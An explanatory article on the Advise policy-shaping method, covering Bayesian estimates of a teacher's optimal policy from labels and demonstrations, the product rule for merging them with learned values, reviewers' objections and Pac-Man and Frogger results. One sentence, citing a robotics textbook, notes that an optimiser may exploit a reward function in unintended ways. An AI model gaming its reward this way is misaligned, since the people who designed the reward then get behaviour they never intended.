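# Estimating a human teacher's optimal policy and combining it with what an agent learns from experience

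## What does it mean to estimate a teacher's optimal policy and combine it with experience?

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program or robot that acts) learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, while in imitation learning it learns from a person's example. One line of research joins the two. The agent estimates how a human teacher thinks one should act, based on what the teacher does or says, and combines that estimate with what it has learned from its own rewards. Both kinds of evidence are noisy, so much of this work uses probability theory to decide how much weight to give each.

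A robot carries parcels from a loading dock to an office. At one junction it can turn into the left hallway or the right one. It has gone left many times and has learned that this is worth 5 points, counting a bonus for delivery and a penalty for every second on the way. It has never gone right, but it has watched a porter make the same delivery three times, and the porter went left twice and right once. Which way should the robot turn next?

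### The vocabulary

A *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, such as a robot's position. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, and a *reward* is the number it receives for doing so. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a policy could be to always turn left at a junction, or to turn left there with probability 0.7.

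The *return* is the total reward from some moment onward, usually with later rewards discounted. A reward t steps from now is then multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. The *Q-value* Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. Below, that policy is the optimal one unless stated otherwise. For example, turning left at the junction has a Q-value of 5.

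Teachers supply evidence in two main forms. A *demonstration* records the states a teacher encountered and the actions the teacher took in them. A *label* is a teacher's judgment, "right" or "wrong", of one action in one state.

To learn from either the teacher or experience, the agent needs Bayes' rule. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule as a general learning process. The *prior* is the probability the agent gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. The *likelihood* is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis were true. The agent multiplies the two for each hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. This gives the *posterior*, the agent's belief after seeing the evidence.

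### A model of a fallible teacher

The likelihood is where the teacher comes in. The robot cannot learn anything from the porter's turns without some assumption about how the porter's choices relate to the value of the hallways. The usual assumption is the softmax model, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q(s,a))

A teacher in state s takes action a with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's Q-value. The *rationality parameter* β sets how strongly the teacher favors actions with higher Q-values. At β = 0 the teacher picks at random, and as β goes to infinity the teacher always picks the best action. An action whose Q-value is d higher than another's is exp(βd) times as likely, so only differences in Q-value matter. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so β can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards.

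*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) traces the model to the psychologist Duncan Luce's 1959 work, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) lists it among the most common ways to link behaviour to reward. The model is popular partly because it is convenient, but it also has a principled justification. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives it for a person who settles for a choice whose reward is, on average, within some margin of the best. Of all the distributions that meet this condition, the softmax has the maximum entropy, which means it adds the fewest assumptions. A wider margin gives a lower β.

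Suppose the robot at the junction starts with two equally likely hypotheses: the right hallway is a shortcut worth 8 points, or it is a cluttered passage worth 2. The porter knows which is true. With β = 0.3, the porter makes the better turn about 71 percent of the time. The single right turn cancels one of the two left turns, so the robot is left with the evidence of one left turn and ends up 71 percent confident that the right hallway is the poor one.

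The same three demonstrations give different results under different assumptions about the porter. With β = 1, the robot's confidence rises to 95 percent. With β = 0, it stays at 50 percent, because random turns carry no information. With an infinite β, the confidence can't be calculated, because a perfect teacher would never have wavered and the evidence is therefore impossible under both hypotheses. Choosing β means making a claim about the teacher, and that claim can affect the answer as much as anything the teacher did.

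The softmax also relies on some less obvious assumptions. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), which used it to infer a teacher's rewards from behaviour, states two of these: the teacher is trying to collect reward, not exploring, and the teacher's policy stays the same throughout. A porter who took the right hallway once out of curiosity violates the first. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that the softmax describes a failure to optimise and is not in itself a model of learning. Modelling a teacher who is still learning about the building requires an extra assumption, such as that the teacher's estimates of value approach the truth over time.

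A single β cannot distinguish a teacher who deliberates carefully but has wrong information from one who is well informed but careless. *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning* (Hao, Jain and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses two parameters. Knowledgeability measures how accurately the expert knows the values, and deliberateness measures how reliably the expert acts on that knowledge.

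### Three things called "Bayes-optimal"

The problem in its present wording comes from *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013), which introduced an algorithm named Advise. The paper describes Advise as a way of estimating "a human's Bayes optimal feedback policy", together with a technique for combining the estimate with a policy learned from reward. "Bayes optimal" describes the estimate, not how the human acts. The agent sees some "right" and "wrong" labels and assumes that each agrees with the optimal policy with probability C (the *consistency*) and that exactly one action per state is best. It then uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability that each action is the best one. In this model the human knows the right answer, but noise between what the human means and what the agent receives makes some labels wrong.

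The result is a *probability-of-optimality policy*, which picks each action with the probability that the action is the best one. With the beliefs from the porter's example at β = 0.3, the robot would turn left 71 percent of the time and right 29 percent. The porter gave demonstrations, whereas Advise takes labels, but the rule for acting is the same once the agent has a posterior. Acting this way is equivalent to *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent draws one possible world from its current beliefs and takes the best action in it.

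A second usage refers to the policy with the highest expected return given the agent's beliefs. The right hallway is worth 8 points with probability 0.29 and 2 points with probability 0.71, or about 3.7 on average. The left hallway is worth 5, so the robot should turn left every time. The two rules can also favour different actions, because a probability-of-optimality policy ignores how much better one action is than another. If the shortcut had been worth 20 points, with the same 29 percent belief in it, the right hallway would have averaged about 7.2. The robot should then always turn right, even though right is still probably the worse hallway.

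In this second usage, the agent plans as if its beliefs would never change. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, describe the standard method, which uses a "mean MDP". A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual mathematical model of a task, made up of its states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. The mean MDP is the average of all the tasks the agent considers possible. The agent solves it, acts, updates its beliefs and solves again.

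The third usage drops the assumption that the robot's beliefs stay fixed. If the robot has ten deliveries to make, trying the right hallway once could be worthwhile, because the robot would then know which hallway to use for the other nine. Going left ten times earns 50. Trying right first earns 80 if the shortcut exists and 47 if it does not (2 points for the wasted trip and 45 for the rest), which averages about 56.5, so exploring is better. It is still slightly better with three deliveries left, but not with two. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey of the field, defines a Bayes-optimal policy as one that weighs an action's reward together with the information it brings, because the agent can use that information to earn more reward later. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that optimal exploration does not try to reduce uncertainty that has no bearing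 on future returns.

The robot's best choice here also depends on how reliable it assumes the teacher is. At β = 1, it is 95 percent sure that the right hallway is poor, and trying that hallway first averages about 48.6 over ten trips, so the robot should never try it. If the porter was less reliable than β = 1 implies, the robot may never find the shortcut.

*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes the second and third usages. In the third, the value of a situation depends on both the physical state s and the current belief P, and planning accounts for how each possible observation would change P. If the belief is frozen, planning no longer accounts for those changes, so the decision problem is different. The literature does not name the two usages consistently, and even this paper applies "Bayes-optimal" to the policy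 that maximises return averaged over a fixed posterior. The plain definition, the policy with the highest expected return given everything the agent believes, covers the third usage so long as the policy may respond to what the agent learns along the way.

Not everyone uses the third approach, mostly because it takes too much computation. In a task where any state can lead to any other, the 2016 survey counts |S|^t reachable combinations of state and belief after t steps, where |S| is the number of states. Ten states and ten steps already give ten billion, so practical methods approximate. No version guarantees the right answer, either. *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* (2011) warns that a Bayes-optimal policy, which is the best choice given the agent's beliefs, need not be optimal for the world the agent is actually in, because those beliefs may be wrong.

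### From labels to demonstrations

Advise learned from labels alone. Its inventors wanted people to be able to criticise an agent's behaviour without performing the task themselves. Demonstrations had a longer history, and Griffith and colleagues cite earlier work that used them to infer a teacher's goal, to give an agent's exploration a starting point, and in some cases to replace exploration entirely.

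Later work adds demonstrations to much the same scheme. *Bayesian Q-learning With Imperfect Expert Demonstrations* (2022) builds on the same kind of learner as Advise, one that keeps a probability distribution for each Q-value instead of a single number. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) uses demonstrations alongside a policy that is Bayes-optimal in the sense that it accounts for the value of information.

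Jeon and colleagues treat both demonstrations and feedback as choices that a person makes, more or less rationally, from a set of options. A demonstrator chooses one course of action from all the possible ones, though nobody lists the alternatives. Someone who gives praise or punishment chooses between two signals. In practice, the two differ in coverage, because feedback applies to whatever the agent happened to try, including its mistakes, while demonstrations cover the situations a competent person reaches.

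### Why use both sources

Demonstrations are usually few, and an agent that copies them can drift into states the teacher never visited, where it has no example to follow. The demonstrations also contain the teacher's mistakes. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) calls their quality an upper bound on what a learner trained on them can achieve.

That claim is a little too strong for an agent that estimates what the teacher was aiming at instead of copying the teacher's actions. If the right-hand hallway is the poor one, the porter with β = 0.3 averages about 4.1 points a trip, and a robot that reproduces the porter's habits will average the same. A robot that always takes the porter's more frequent turn gets 5. Choosing the more frequent action can remove careless slips, but the agent needs some other measure of success to correct a mistake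 the teacher makes consistently.

Learning from reward alone is difficult. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, points out that reward functions are hard to design and that an optimiser may exploit them in ways nobody intended. Trial and error also takes many attempts, and on a physical robot some of them break things. A few demonstrations can steer the agent towards the promising part of the task, and rewards can then show where the teacher was wrong. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method for this case that uses demonstrations, even suboptimal ones, throughout training, and reports performance above the demonstrator's.

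### The two choices every method makes

The designer first chooses whether to model the teacher as a source of labels that are right with probability C, as a softmax chooser with some β, or as something more elaborate.

The second is where the agent combines the two sources. It can combine them at the level of actions, by deriving one policy from the teacher and another from its own rewards, then multiplying their probabilities for each action and rescaling. This is the *product rule* that Advise uses. If the teacher's evidence gives left a probability of 71 percent and the agent's own experience gives it 60 percent, the product rule gives it 79 percent. The rule needs only a probability for each action from each policy, but it still ignores the stakes, as described above.

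Evidence from the teacher and from experience can also be combined in the agent's beliefs, as it was for the parcel robot. Hao and colleagues update a single posterior with both the expert's actions and the observed rewards, and the agent acts on the result. This preserves information about how much is at stake in each choice. But the agent needs an explicit model of how the teacher's behaviour depends on the values, and errors in that model directly affect the posterior.

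An agent can also combine the estimated teacher policy with its own experience in the training objective. It maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a *reference policy* μ, which here usually imitates people. The penalty is α times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Lin and colleagues, who use such a penalty to keep a learner close to previously recorded data, show that the best policy under it is proportional to μ(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α), where Q now includes future penalties. This again multiplies two factors, the reference policy and a softmax of the learned values. α determines which factor dominates, and unlike C or β it does not describe the teacher, so someone has to choose it on other grounds.

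## How does the original method turn a teacher's labels into a policy and merge it with experience?

Advise turns the teacher's labels into a policy, then uses the product rule to merge it with what the agent learns from experience. Both steps are applications of Bayes' rule.

Griffith and colleagues imagined a person who watches an agent learn and occasionally comments. After each action, the person gives a label with probability L, and a label agrees with the optimal policy with probability C, called the consistency. The agent applies every label to the action it has just performed. Because people react late, some labels will be applied to the next action instead of the intended one. Griffith and colleagues left this problem, known as credit assignment, to future work, and their model treats late labels as additional noise.

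L does not appear in any of the formulas below. It affects how fast labels accumulate, but the agent draws no conclusion from silence.

The agent has to weigh the teacher's labels against each other because some of them may be mistaken. If it ruled out every action labelled "wrong", which would work if the labels were never mistaken, a single mistaken label could permanently remove the best action.

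### What the labels on one action are worth

Suppose an action has collected u "right" labels and v "wrong" ones. If the action is optimal, each "right" label had probability C and each "wrong" label had probability 1−C, so the whole record had probability C^u (1−C)^v. If the action is not optimal, the two swap places and the record had probability (1−C)^u C^v. Griffith and colleagues treat the two hypotheses as equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule then gives

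P(optimal | labels) = C^u (1−C)^v / [C^u (1−C)^v + (1−C)^u C^v]

Dividing the top and the bottom by C^v (1−C)^v leaves an expression that depends only on the difference Δ = u − v:

P(optimal | labels) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1−C)^Δ)

At C = 0.8, an action with one more "right" label than "wrong" has an 80 percent chance of being optimal. A lead of two raises this to 94 percent, and a lead of three to 98.5 percent. An action with no labels stays at 50 percent.

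The odds that the action is optimal are (C/(1−C))^Δ, so at C = 0.8 each "right" label multiplies them by 4 and each "wrong" label divides them by 4. Twelve "right" and ten "wrong" labels therefore have the same effect as two "right" labels alone. The agent is given C in advance and never updates it from the labels, even though a teacher who keeps contradicting themselves is probably not 80 percent reliable.

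At C = 0.5 the ratio is 1 and labels have no effect. Below 0.5, a "right" label counts against an action, so a teacher who is usually wrong is as useful as one who is usually right, as long as C reflects how often the teacher's labels are correct.

### Only one action can be best

So far, a label on one action has no bearing on the others, which makes sense if several actions in a state may be optimal. But Advise assumes that each state has exactly one optimal action, so praise for turning left is also evidence against turning right.

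The assumption makes the calculation manageable as well. If any combination of n actions might be optimal, there are 2^n hypotheses to compare, or 16 for an agent that can move in four directions. If exactly one action is best, there are only n. Under the hypothesis that action a is the best one, the labels on a contribute a factor of C^Δa, and the labels on each other action j contribute (1−C)^Δj. Multiplying these gives the teacher policy:

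π_F(a) ∝ C^Δa (1−C)^(sum of Δj over the other actions)

Griffith and colleagues print the formula in this form and treat the result as the probability of taking the action. The raw values do not sum to one, and some can exceed one, so the agent has to rescale them. Dividing every value by (1−C) raised to the sum of all the Δs gives a simpler version of the same policy:

π_F(a) ∝ (C/(1−C))^Δa

Each action's weight is the odds from the previous calculation. With C = 0.8 and three actions with Δ = (2, −1, 0), the weights are 16, 1/4 and 1, which sum to 17.25, so π_F is about (0.93, 0.01, 0.06). The teacher has not labelled the third action, but its probability has fallen from a third to 6 percent because the first action has more positive labels than negative ones.

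Later papers do not always use this version. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, presents the formula for an action judged alone as the Advise policy. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues used the same formula, with C set to 0.7, when they tested the method with 26 people.

Judging each action alone makes a larger difference than it seems to. The three actions in the example then score 0.94, 0.2 and 0.5, which rescale to 0.57, 0.12 and 0.30. An action without labels scores 0.5 and no action can score more than 1, so praise can make an action at most twice as likely as an unlabelled one. Enough "wrong" labels, however, can push an action's score towards zero. This version therefore mostly steers the agent away from bad actions. That may suit a task with several good routes, such as the one Cederborg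 and colleagues used, but it is a different model of what the teacher means.

### Getting a policy from experience

The teacher policy gives each action the probability that it is the best one. To combine this policy with experience, the agent needs the same kind of probability from its own rewards, which ordinary Q-learning does not provide. A Q-learning agent keeps a single number, Q(s,a), for each action a in each state s. When it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state t, it moves Q(s,a) part of the way towards r plus γ times the highest Q-value in t. Q(s,a) does not show whether it is based on one attempt or a thousand.

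Dearden, Friedman and Russell (1998), in *Bayesian Q-learning*, replaced the number with a belief. They treat the return from an action as normally distributed with an unknown mean, which is the Q-value, and an unknown spread. They represent the agent's belief about both with a normal-gamma distribution, which takes four numbers: a best guess at the mean, the number of observations that guess is worth, and two more for the spread. This distribution is convenient because updating it on an observed return gives another normal-gamma distribution. If the current guess is 5 and is worth four observations, a new return of 10 moves it to (4 × 5 + 10)/5 = 6, and the new guess is worth five.

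The agent never observes a full return. It observes one reward and the next state, and has to estimate the rest. Dearden and colleagues propose two methods for doing this. The simpler one, moment updating, uses the agent's current belief about the return from the next state, assuming the agent will take the apparently best action there. But it then gives this estimate as much weight as an observed return, so the agent becomes confident too quickly and may settle on a poor action. The other method, mixture updating, averages over the possible future returns. It is more cautious but requires numerical integration.

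To turn these beliefs into a policy, the agent repeatedly draws one possible Q-value for each action and counts how often each action has the highest value. If the three actions rank highest in 200, 500 and 300 of 1,000 draws, the experience policy π_R is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3).

An agent learning from rewards alone could draw once and take the action with the highest sampled value, which is Thompson sampling (Dearden and colleagues call it Q-value sampling). Advise draws repeatedly because it needs the actual probabilities to multiply. Dearden and colleagues also proposed choosing actions by adding each action's expected value to the expected benefit of learning its true value. This method outperformed Q-value sampling in their tests, but it produces scores, which can't replace probabilities in the product.

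Overconfidence is a bigger problem for Advise than for a lone learner, because an overconfident experience policy also outweighs the teacher's labels. To address this, Griffith and colleagues borrowed a parameter, θ, from *Competing with Humans at Fantasy Football* (Matthews, Ramchurn and Chalkiadakis, 2012), which describes an automated manager for an online football game. In that paper, θ sets the spread of the belief about a new action's value, in proportion to the initial estimate of that value. A larger θ keeps the agent exploring for longer. Griffith and colleagues tuned θ by hand until Bayesian Q-learning performed close to optimally, and settled on 0.5 for a small version of Pac-Man and 0.0001 for a small version of Frogger.

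### Multiplying the two policies

In theory, either source would be enough given unlimited time. Dearden and colleagues prove that under moment updating the estimated values converge to the true ones if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Griffith and colleagues argue that the labels will also identify the best action eventually, provided that L is above zero and C is not exactly 0.5. Combining the two matters in the meantime, while neither policy is certain. The product rule is

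π(a) ∝ π_R(a) × π_F(a)

For the running example with C = 0.8, this gives:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net labels, Δ | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Teacher policy, π_F | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Experience policy, π_R | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Product before rescaling | 0.186 | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Combined policy, π | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The first action ranks last in the agent's experience, but the combined policy still picks it 88 percent of the time because the labels favour it over the second action by 64 to 1, while experience favours the second by only 2.5 to 1. If the scores for each action judged alone replaced π_F, the combined policy would pick the first action only 43 percent of the time.

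The rule is equivalent to drawing one action from each policy, redrawing both until they match, and taking the matching action. This gives exactly the probabilities in the bottom row. In the example, each pair of draws has about a 21 percent chance of matching.

Because the two policies are multiplied, an action that either one gives zero probability also has zero probability in the combined policy. If π_R gives an action zero probability, no number of "right" labels can change that. This can happen by accident when the agent estimates π_R by counting draws. An action with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the best will usually win none of 1,000 draws, so its estimated probability will be zero. The teacher policy gives every action a nonzero probability for any C strictly between 0 and 1.

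Cederborg and colleagues also use the product rule, but they get π_R from ordinary Q-learning rather than Bayesian Q-learning. They apply the softmax again, this time to the agent's Q-values, making each action's probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), with the constant τ set to 1.5. These probabilities don't measure how sure the agent is that an action is best. In their version of Pac-Man, a food pellet is worth 10 points, and a 10-point difference in Q-values gives odds of nearly 800 to 1, no matter how much experience the estimates are based on. The product is still a usable rule for choosing actions, but the derivation below does not cover it.

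### Why multiply?

Griffith and colleagues multiply the two policies rather than averaging them. To support this choice, they cite *Combining probabilities* (Bailer-Jones and Smith, 2011), a technical note from the Gaia star-mapping mission. One Gaia classifier used an object's spectrum to estimate whether it was a star or a quasar, and others used different measurements, such as brightness. The astronomers wanted a single probability from all of them.

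The same argument works for a best action a*, with D_R for the agent's rewards and D_F for the teacher's labels. Bayes' rule gives

P(a* | D_R, D_F) ∝ P(D_R, D_F | a*) P(a*)

If the rewards and labels are independent once a* is known, the joint likelihood splits in two:

P(a* | D_R, D_F) ∝ P(D_R | a*) P(D_F | a*) P(a*)

By Bayes' rule once more, each likelihood is proportional to the matching posterior divided by the prior. Substituting both gives

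P(a* | D_R, D_F) ∝ P(a* | D_R) P(a* | D_F) / P(a*)

The two terms in the numerator are π_R and π_F. Each posterior already includes the prior P(a*), so their product counts it twice, and the division removes the extra copy. If the prior is uniform, P(a*) is the same for every action and cancels when the agent normalizes, leaving the product rule.

A prior that is not uniform can distort the combined policy. Suppose both policies start from a belief of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and no evidence has arrived. Multiplying them gives about (0.82, 0.09, 0.09), so the agent becomes much more confident without learning anything. Dividing by the prior restores (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Bailer-Jones and Smith show that with N sources, the agent has to divide by the prior N−1 times.

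Advise avoids this problem because the formula for π_F assumes a uniform prior and the Q-value beliefs start out the same for every action. Only π_F needs the uniform prior, though. With that prior, π_F is proportional to the likelihood of the labels alone, so the product rule applies Bayes' rule once, with π_R as the prior. Any initial belief about the best action can go into π_R, where it counts once.

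*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) uses π_R as the prior over which action is best when estimating a teacher's consistency from the labels. It also extends the product to several teachers, each with their own C. If a teacher with C = 0.8 calls an action "right" and another with C = 0.6 calls it "wrong", the first label multiplies the action's weight by 4 and the second divides it by 1.5, for a net factor of about 2.7.

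Independence is harder to guarantee than a uniform prior. Bailer-Jones and Smith give the example of two rugby fans who sit different exams on a Monday morning, after a late match on Sunday night. If one does badly, someone who doesn't know about the match has more reason to suspect there was one, and so to expect a bad result from the other. For someone who already knows about the match, the first result gives no further information about the second.

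In Advise, once the best action is known, the labels should give the agent no further information about the rewards. A teacher who bases labels on the agent's score breaks this condition. Suppose the parcel robot gets lucky on one trip down the right-hand hallway. Its own reward raises π_R for turning right, and the teacher, impressed by the same trip, gives labels that raise π_F, so the robot counts the same luck twice. The condition can also fail with a teacher who never sees the score but makes fewer errors when more is at stake, because the stakes then affect both the labels and the rewards.

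The formula for π_F also requires the labels to be independent of one another. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is only an approximation, because a person who misjudges an action once is more likely to misjudge it again. At C = 0.8, five "right" labels multiply an action's weight by 1,024. If all five repeat a single misunderstanding, they should count for little more than one label, which would multiply the weight by 4.

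### Entering a demonstration as labels

One reviewer of the 2013 paper questioned the need for labels, arguing that an agent given demonstrations could start from a good policy and improve from there. Griffith and colleagues replied that criticising an agent is sometimes easier than performing the whole task perfectly, that people are not confident about what to do in every situation, and that they wanted to find out how much an agent could gain from sparse comments. They added that the two approaches can complement each other, since a complete trajectory can be converted into state-by-state feedback and used directly in Advise.

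The reply does not explain the conversion. The obvious way is to add one "correct" label to the teacher's action for each state in the recording. With two actions, this matches the softmax calculation exactly. For the porter with β = 0.3, C is 0.71. Entering the two left turns and one right turn as labels gives left a weight of (0.71/0.29)^2 and right a weight of 0.71/0.29, so left again gets a probability of 71 percent.

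With more than two actions, the conversion wastes evidence. Suppose there are K actions and the teacher demonstrates the best one with probability C, and otherwise picks one of the other K−1 at random. Each wrong action then has a probability of (1−C)/(K−1). Seeing the teacher take action a favours "a is best" over "b is best" by a factor of

C / [(1−C)/(K−1)] = C(K−1)/(1−C)

A "right" label on action a favours it by a factor of only C/(1−C). With four actions and C = 0.8, the factor is 12 for a demonstrated action and 4 for a label. An agent with no other evidence should be 80 percent sure that the demonstrated action is the best one, but converting the demonstration to a "right" label leaves it only 57 percent sure. A label carries less evidence because it has only two possible values. A teacher who mislabels a bad action always calls it "right", but a teacher who demonstrates a bad action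 by mistake picks that particular one only a third of the time.

It is simpler to multiply an action's weight by C(K−1)/(1−C) each time the teacher demonstrates it than to convert the demonstration into labels. Labels and demonstrations can then contribute to the same teacher policy. Even if the conversion also added a "wrong" label to every action the teacher did not take, the factor would be 4 × 4 = 16, which is too large for four actions, correct for five and too small for six or more.

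The calculation still assumes that the teacher's errors are spread evenly across the wrong actions. Real mistakes probably cluster on actions nearly as good as the best, as they do in the softmax model. If so, a demonstration is weaker evidence against a nearly optimal action than the formula implies, and stronger evidence against a much worse one.

In states that the demonstrations never reach, all the Δs are zero, so π_F is uniform and the combined policy equals π_R. The agent then relies on its own experience, whereas an agent that only imitates would have no guidance. However, Advise keeps a separate tally for each state, so a label in one state has no influence on a nearly identical one. Yamagata and colleagues note that the method requires discrete states and actions, and that dividing a continuous task into many small pieces leaves fewer labels for each.

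### The reviewers' other objections

The same reviewer thought that multiplying the two policies gives them equal weight even when one is less reliable, and suggested using C to decide how much the teacher should count. Griffith and colleagues replied that the rule already does this. When C is close to one half, the teacher policy is nearly uniform, so multiplying by it changes little. In the running example, if C is 0.55 instead of 0.8, the same labels give π_F ≈ (0.45, 0.25, 0.30) and a combined policy of about (0.30, 0.41, 0.30), so the agent goes back to preferring the second action.

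The reply is correct as long as both policies are as uncertain as their evidence warrants. Griffith and colleagues knew that the experience policy did not meet this condition, because Bayesian Q-learning converges too quickly. They kept the product rule and adjusted θ instead. They describe Advise as having only one input parameter, C. This is fair in that θ belongs to the reward learner and they tuned it for that learner's benefit. But θ also determines how much π_R counts relative to the labels, so tuning it changes the balance between the two sources, and the reviewer was right that this balance needs attention.

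Two reviewers questioned the assumption that each state has only one optimal action. One thought it too strong and asked what would happen if a teacher wavered between two good actions. The other noticed that the paper first treats each action's labels as independent and then uses a formula that contradicts this. Griffith and colleagues replied that Advise can work under either assumption, and that they chose the stricter one because the agent learns more from each label when "yes" to one action means "no" to the others. If the teacher approves of several actions, the agent will still come to prefer them, but more slowly. They also expected a person to favour one optimal action far more often than the rest.

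This seems right for a teacher who approves of every good action. Two actions with a net score of 3 each and a third with no labels get probabilities of 0.496, 0.496 and 0.008 at C = 0.8, and the agent can use either of the first two. It seems less suitable for a teacher who knows one good route and marks every other route "wrong", because π_F then gives low probabilities to good actions. The 2013 experiments did not test this case. Where a state had several optimal actions, Griffith and colleagues subtracted 10 points from the reward for all but one of them, so that the assumption held.

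Sahni, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, studied tasks with several equally good solutions and replaced C with separate probabilities for optimal and non-optimal actions. In their model, an optimal action gets "right" with probability 0.7 and "wrong" with probability 0.3, while a non-optimal action gets them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.6. (The last two sum to only 0.8, but the calculation depends on ratios.) A "right" label then multiplies the odds that an action is optimal by 3.5, and a "wrong" label divides them by 2. Because one label of each kind no longer cancels out, the agent has to count the two kinds separately instead of tracking only their difference Δ.

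The third objection concerned the main advantage claimed for Advise, that it avoids converting "right" and "wrong" into rewards as earlier methods did. The reviewer argued that adding up labels to get Δ turns them into values anyway. Griffith and colleagues agreed that Δ is a value in the sense that it helps estimate how likely an action is to be the right one. But they said it is not a value in the reinforcement learning sense, because it never interacts with the agent's estimates of future reward.

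Mathematically, the reviewer had a point. The teacher policy is proportional to exp(kΔ), where k = log(C/(1−C)), so it is a softmax with Δ in place of the Q-value. The logarithm of the combined policy is log π_R + kΔ plus a constant, so Advise does add a score from the labels to a score from experience. But Advise doesn't require choosing how many points a "right" is worth. For the reward-based methods in their comparison, Griffith and colleagues had to choose between 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 points, and the best choice depended on the game and on how reliable the feedback was. In Advise, C alone determines k, and C has the same meaning in every game.

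Keeping labels out of the value estimates also affects how Advise handles a teacher whose standards change. One reviewer gave the example of a trainer who teaches a rat to pull a chain by rewarding it first for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues replied that the labels guide exploration, and that once they stop, the policy the agent has learned from reward should produce the right behaviour. That is true in the long run, because π_R ends up concentrated on one action and outweighs any number of labels. But labels in Advise do not fade. Ten early "right" labels at C = 0.8 multiply an action's weight by about a million, and if the teacher stops giving labels, that factor remains until the agent's own experience is strong enough to overcome it.

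## Does combining the two policies speed up learning with simulated, human and language-model teachers?

Combining the two policies usually speeds up learning when the advice is good. Most of the evidence comes from small games, often with a program simulating the teacher. In many of these games the agent would eventually find a good policy without advice, so the experiments measure how much reward it collects while it learns.

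### A simulated teacher in Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise in two games. Their Pac-Man had a 5×5 grid, two food pellets and one ghost, and their Frogger had a 4×4 grid, two cars and two water hazards. In both, the agent received +500 points for winning, −500 for dying and −1 for each step. The teacher was a program with a list of the best action in every state, which a person had drawn up. Simulating the teacher let them vary the frequency of labels, L, and their consistency, C.

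The experiments compared Advise with three methods that convert labels into points. Each method counts a "right" as +r and a "wrong" as −r, and keeps the result in a table, H(s,a). It also keeps a weight, B(s,a), which rises by 1 when the teacher labels action a in state s and decays by 0.001 at all other steps.

- Reward shaping adds B × H to the reward from the game.
- Action biasing leaves the reward alone and adds B × H to the Q-value when the agent chooses an action.
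- Control sharing takes the action with the highest H with probability B (capped at 1), and otherwise lets the agent choose from its own experience.

Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had earlier tested eight ways of combining labels with reward and found that action biasing and control sharing worked best.

All four methods ran on top of Bayesian Q-learning, and the learning curves average 500 runs of 300 games each. The scores below give the reward collected over the 300 games relative to Bayesian Q-learning without a teacher, as a fraction of the maximum possible. A score of zero means the teacher made no difference. The first number in each cell is for Pac-Man and the second is for Frogger.

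| | Ideal (L = 1, C = 1) | Reduced consistency (L = 1, C = 0.55) | Reduced frequency (L = 0.1, C = 1) | Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 / 0.45 | −0.01 / 0.02 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 / 0.16 | −0.33 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.25 / 0.09 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 / 0.11 | −0.47 / 0.00 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.05 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 / 0.07 | −2.87 / −0.32 | 0.01 / 0.02 | −0.18 / 0.01 |

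The published table swaps the parameter values of the two middle columns. It lists "reduced consistency" as L = 0.1 and C = 1, and "reduced frequency" as L = 1 and C = 0.55. The paper's text and learning curves use the opposite pairing, which also fits the results better, because labels that are only 55 percent correct carry almost no information.

Advise had the highest average in six of the eight tests. Its lead was largest in the ideal setting, where every label is conclusive, so an agent with four possible moves needs at most four labels in a state to identify the best one. With labels that were 55 percent correct, Advise performed about as well as an agent without a teacher, as it should. Control sharing did far worse in Pac-Man because it kept following a policy that was mostly noise.

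In moderate Pac-Man, both action biasing and reward shaping beat Advise. Griffith and colleagues suggest that labels were frequent enough there to make up for action biasing's excessive trust in them, and that this trust then gave the agent an extra push towards the goal. Action biasing also beat Advise in Frogger when 55 percent of labels were correct, but by less than the variation between runs.

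The comparison favoured Advise because it received the true value of C in every setting, while the other methods kept the parameters that had worked best in the ideal setting. Griffith and colleagues acknowledged that other values might have helped, and retested action biasing with larger rewards per label. At 1,000 points per label, action biasing beat the agent without a teacher in the moderate Pac-Man setting but fell far below it when labels were 55 percent correct. In Frogger, reward shaping with any label reward above 1 point could trap the agent in an endless loop.

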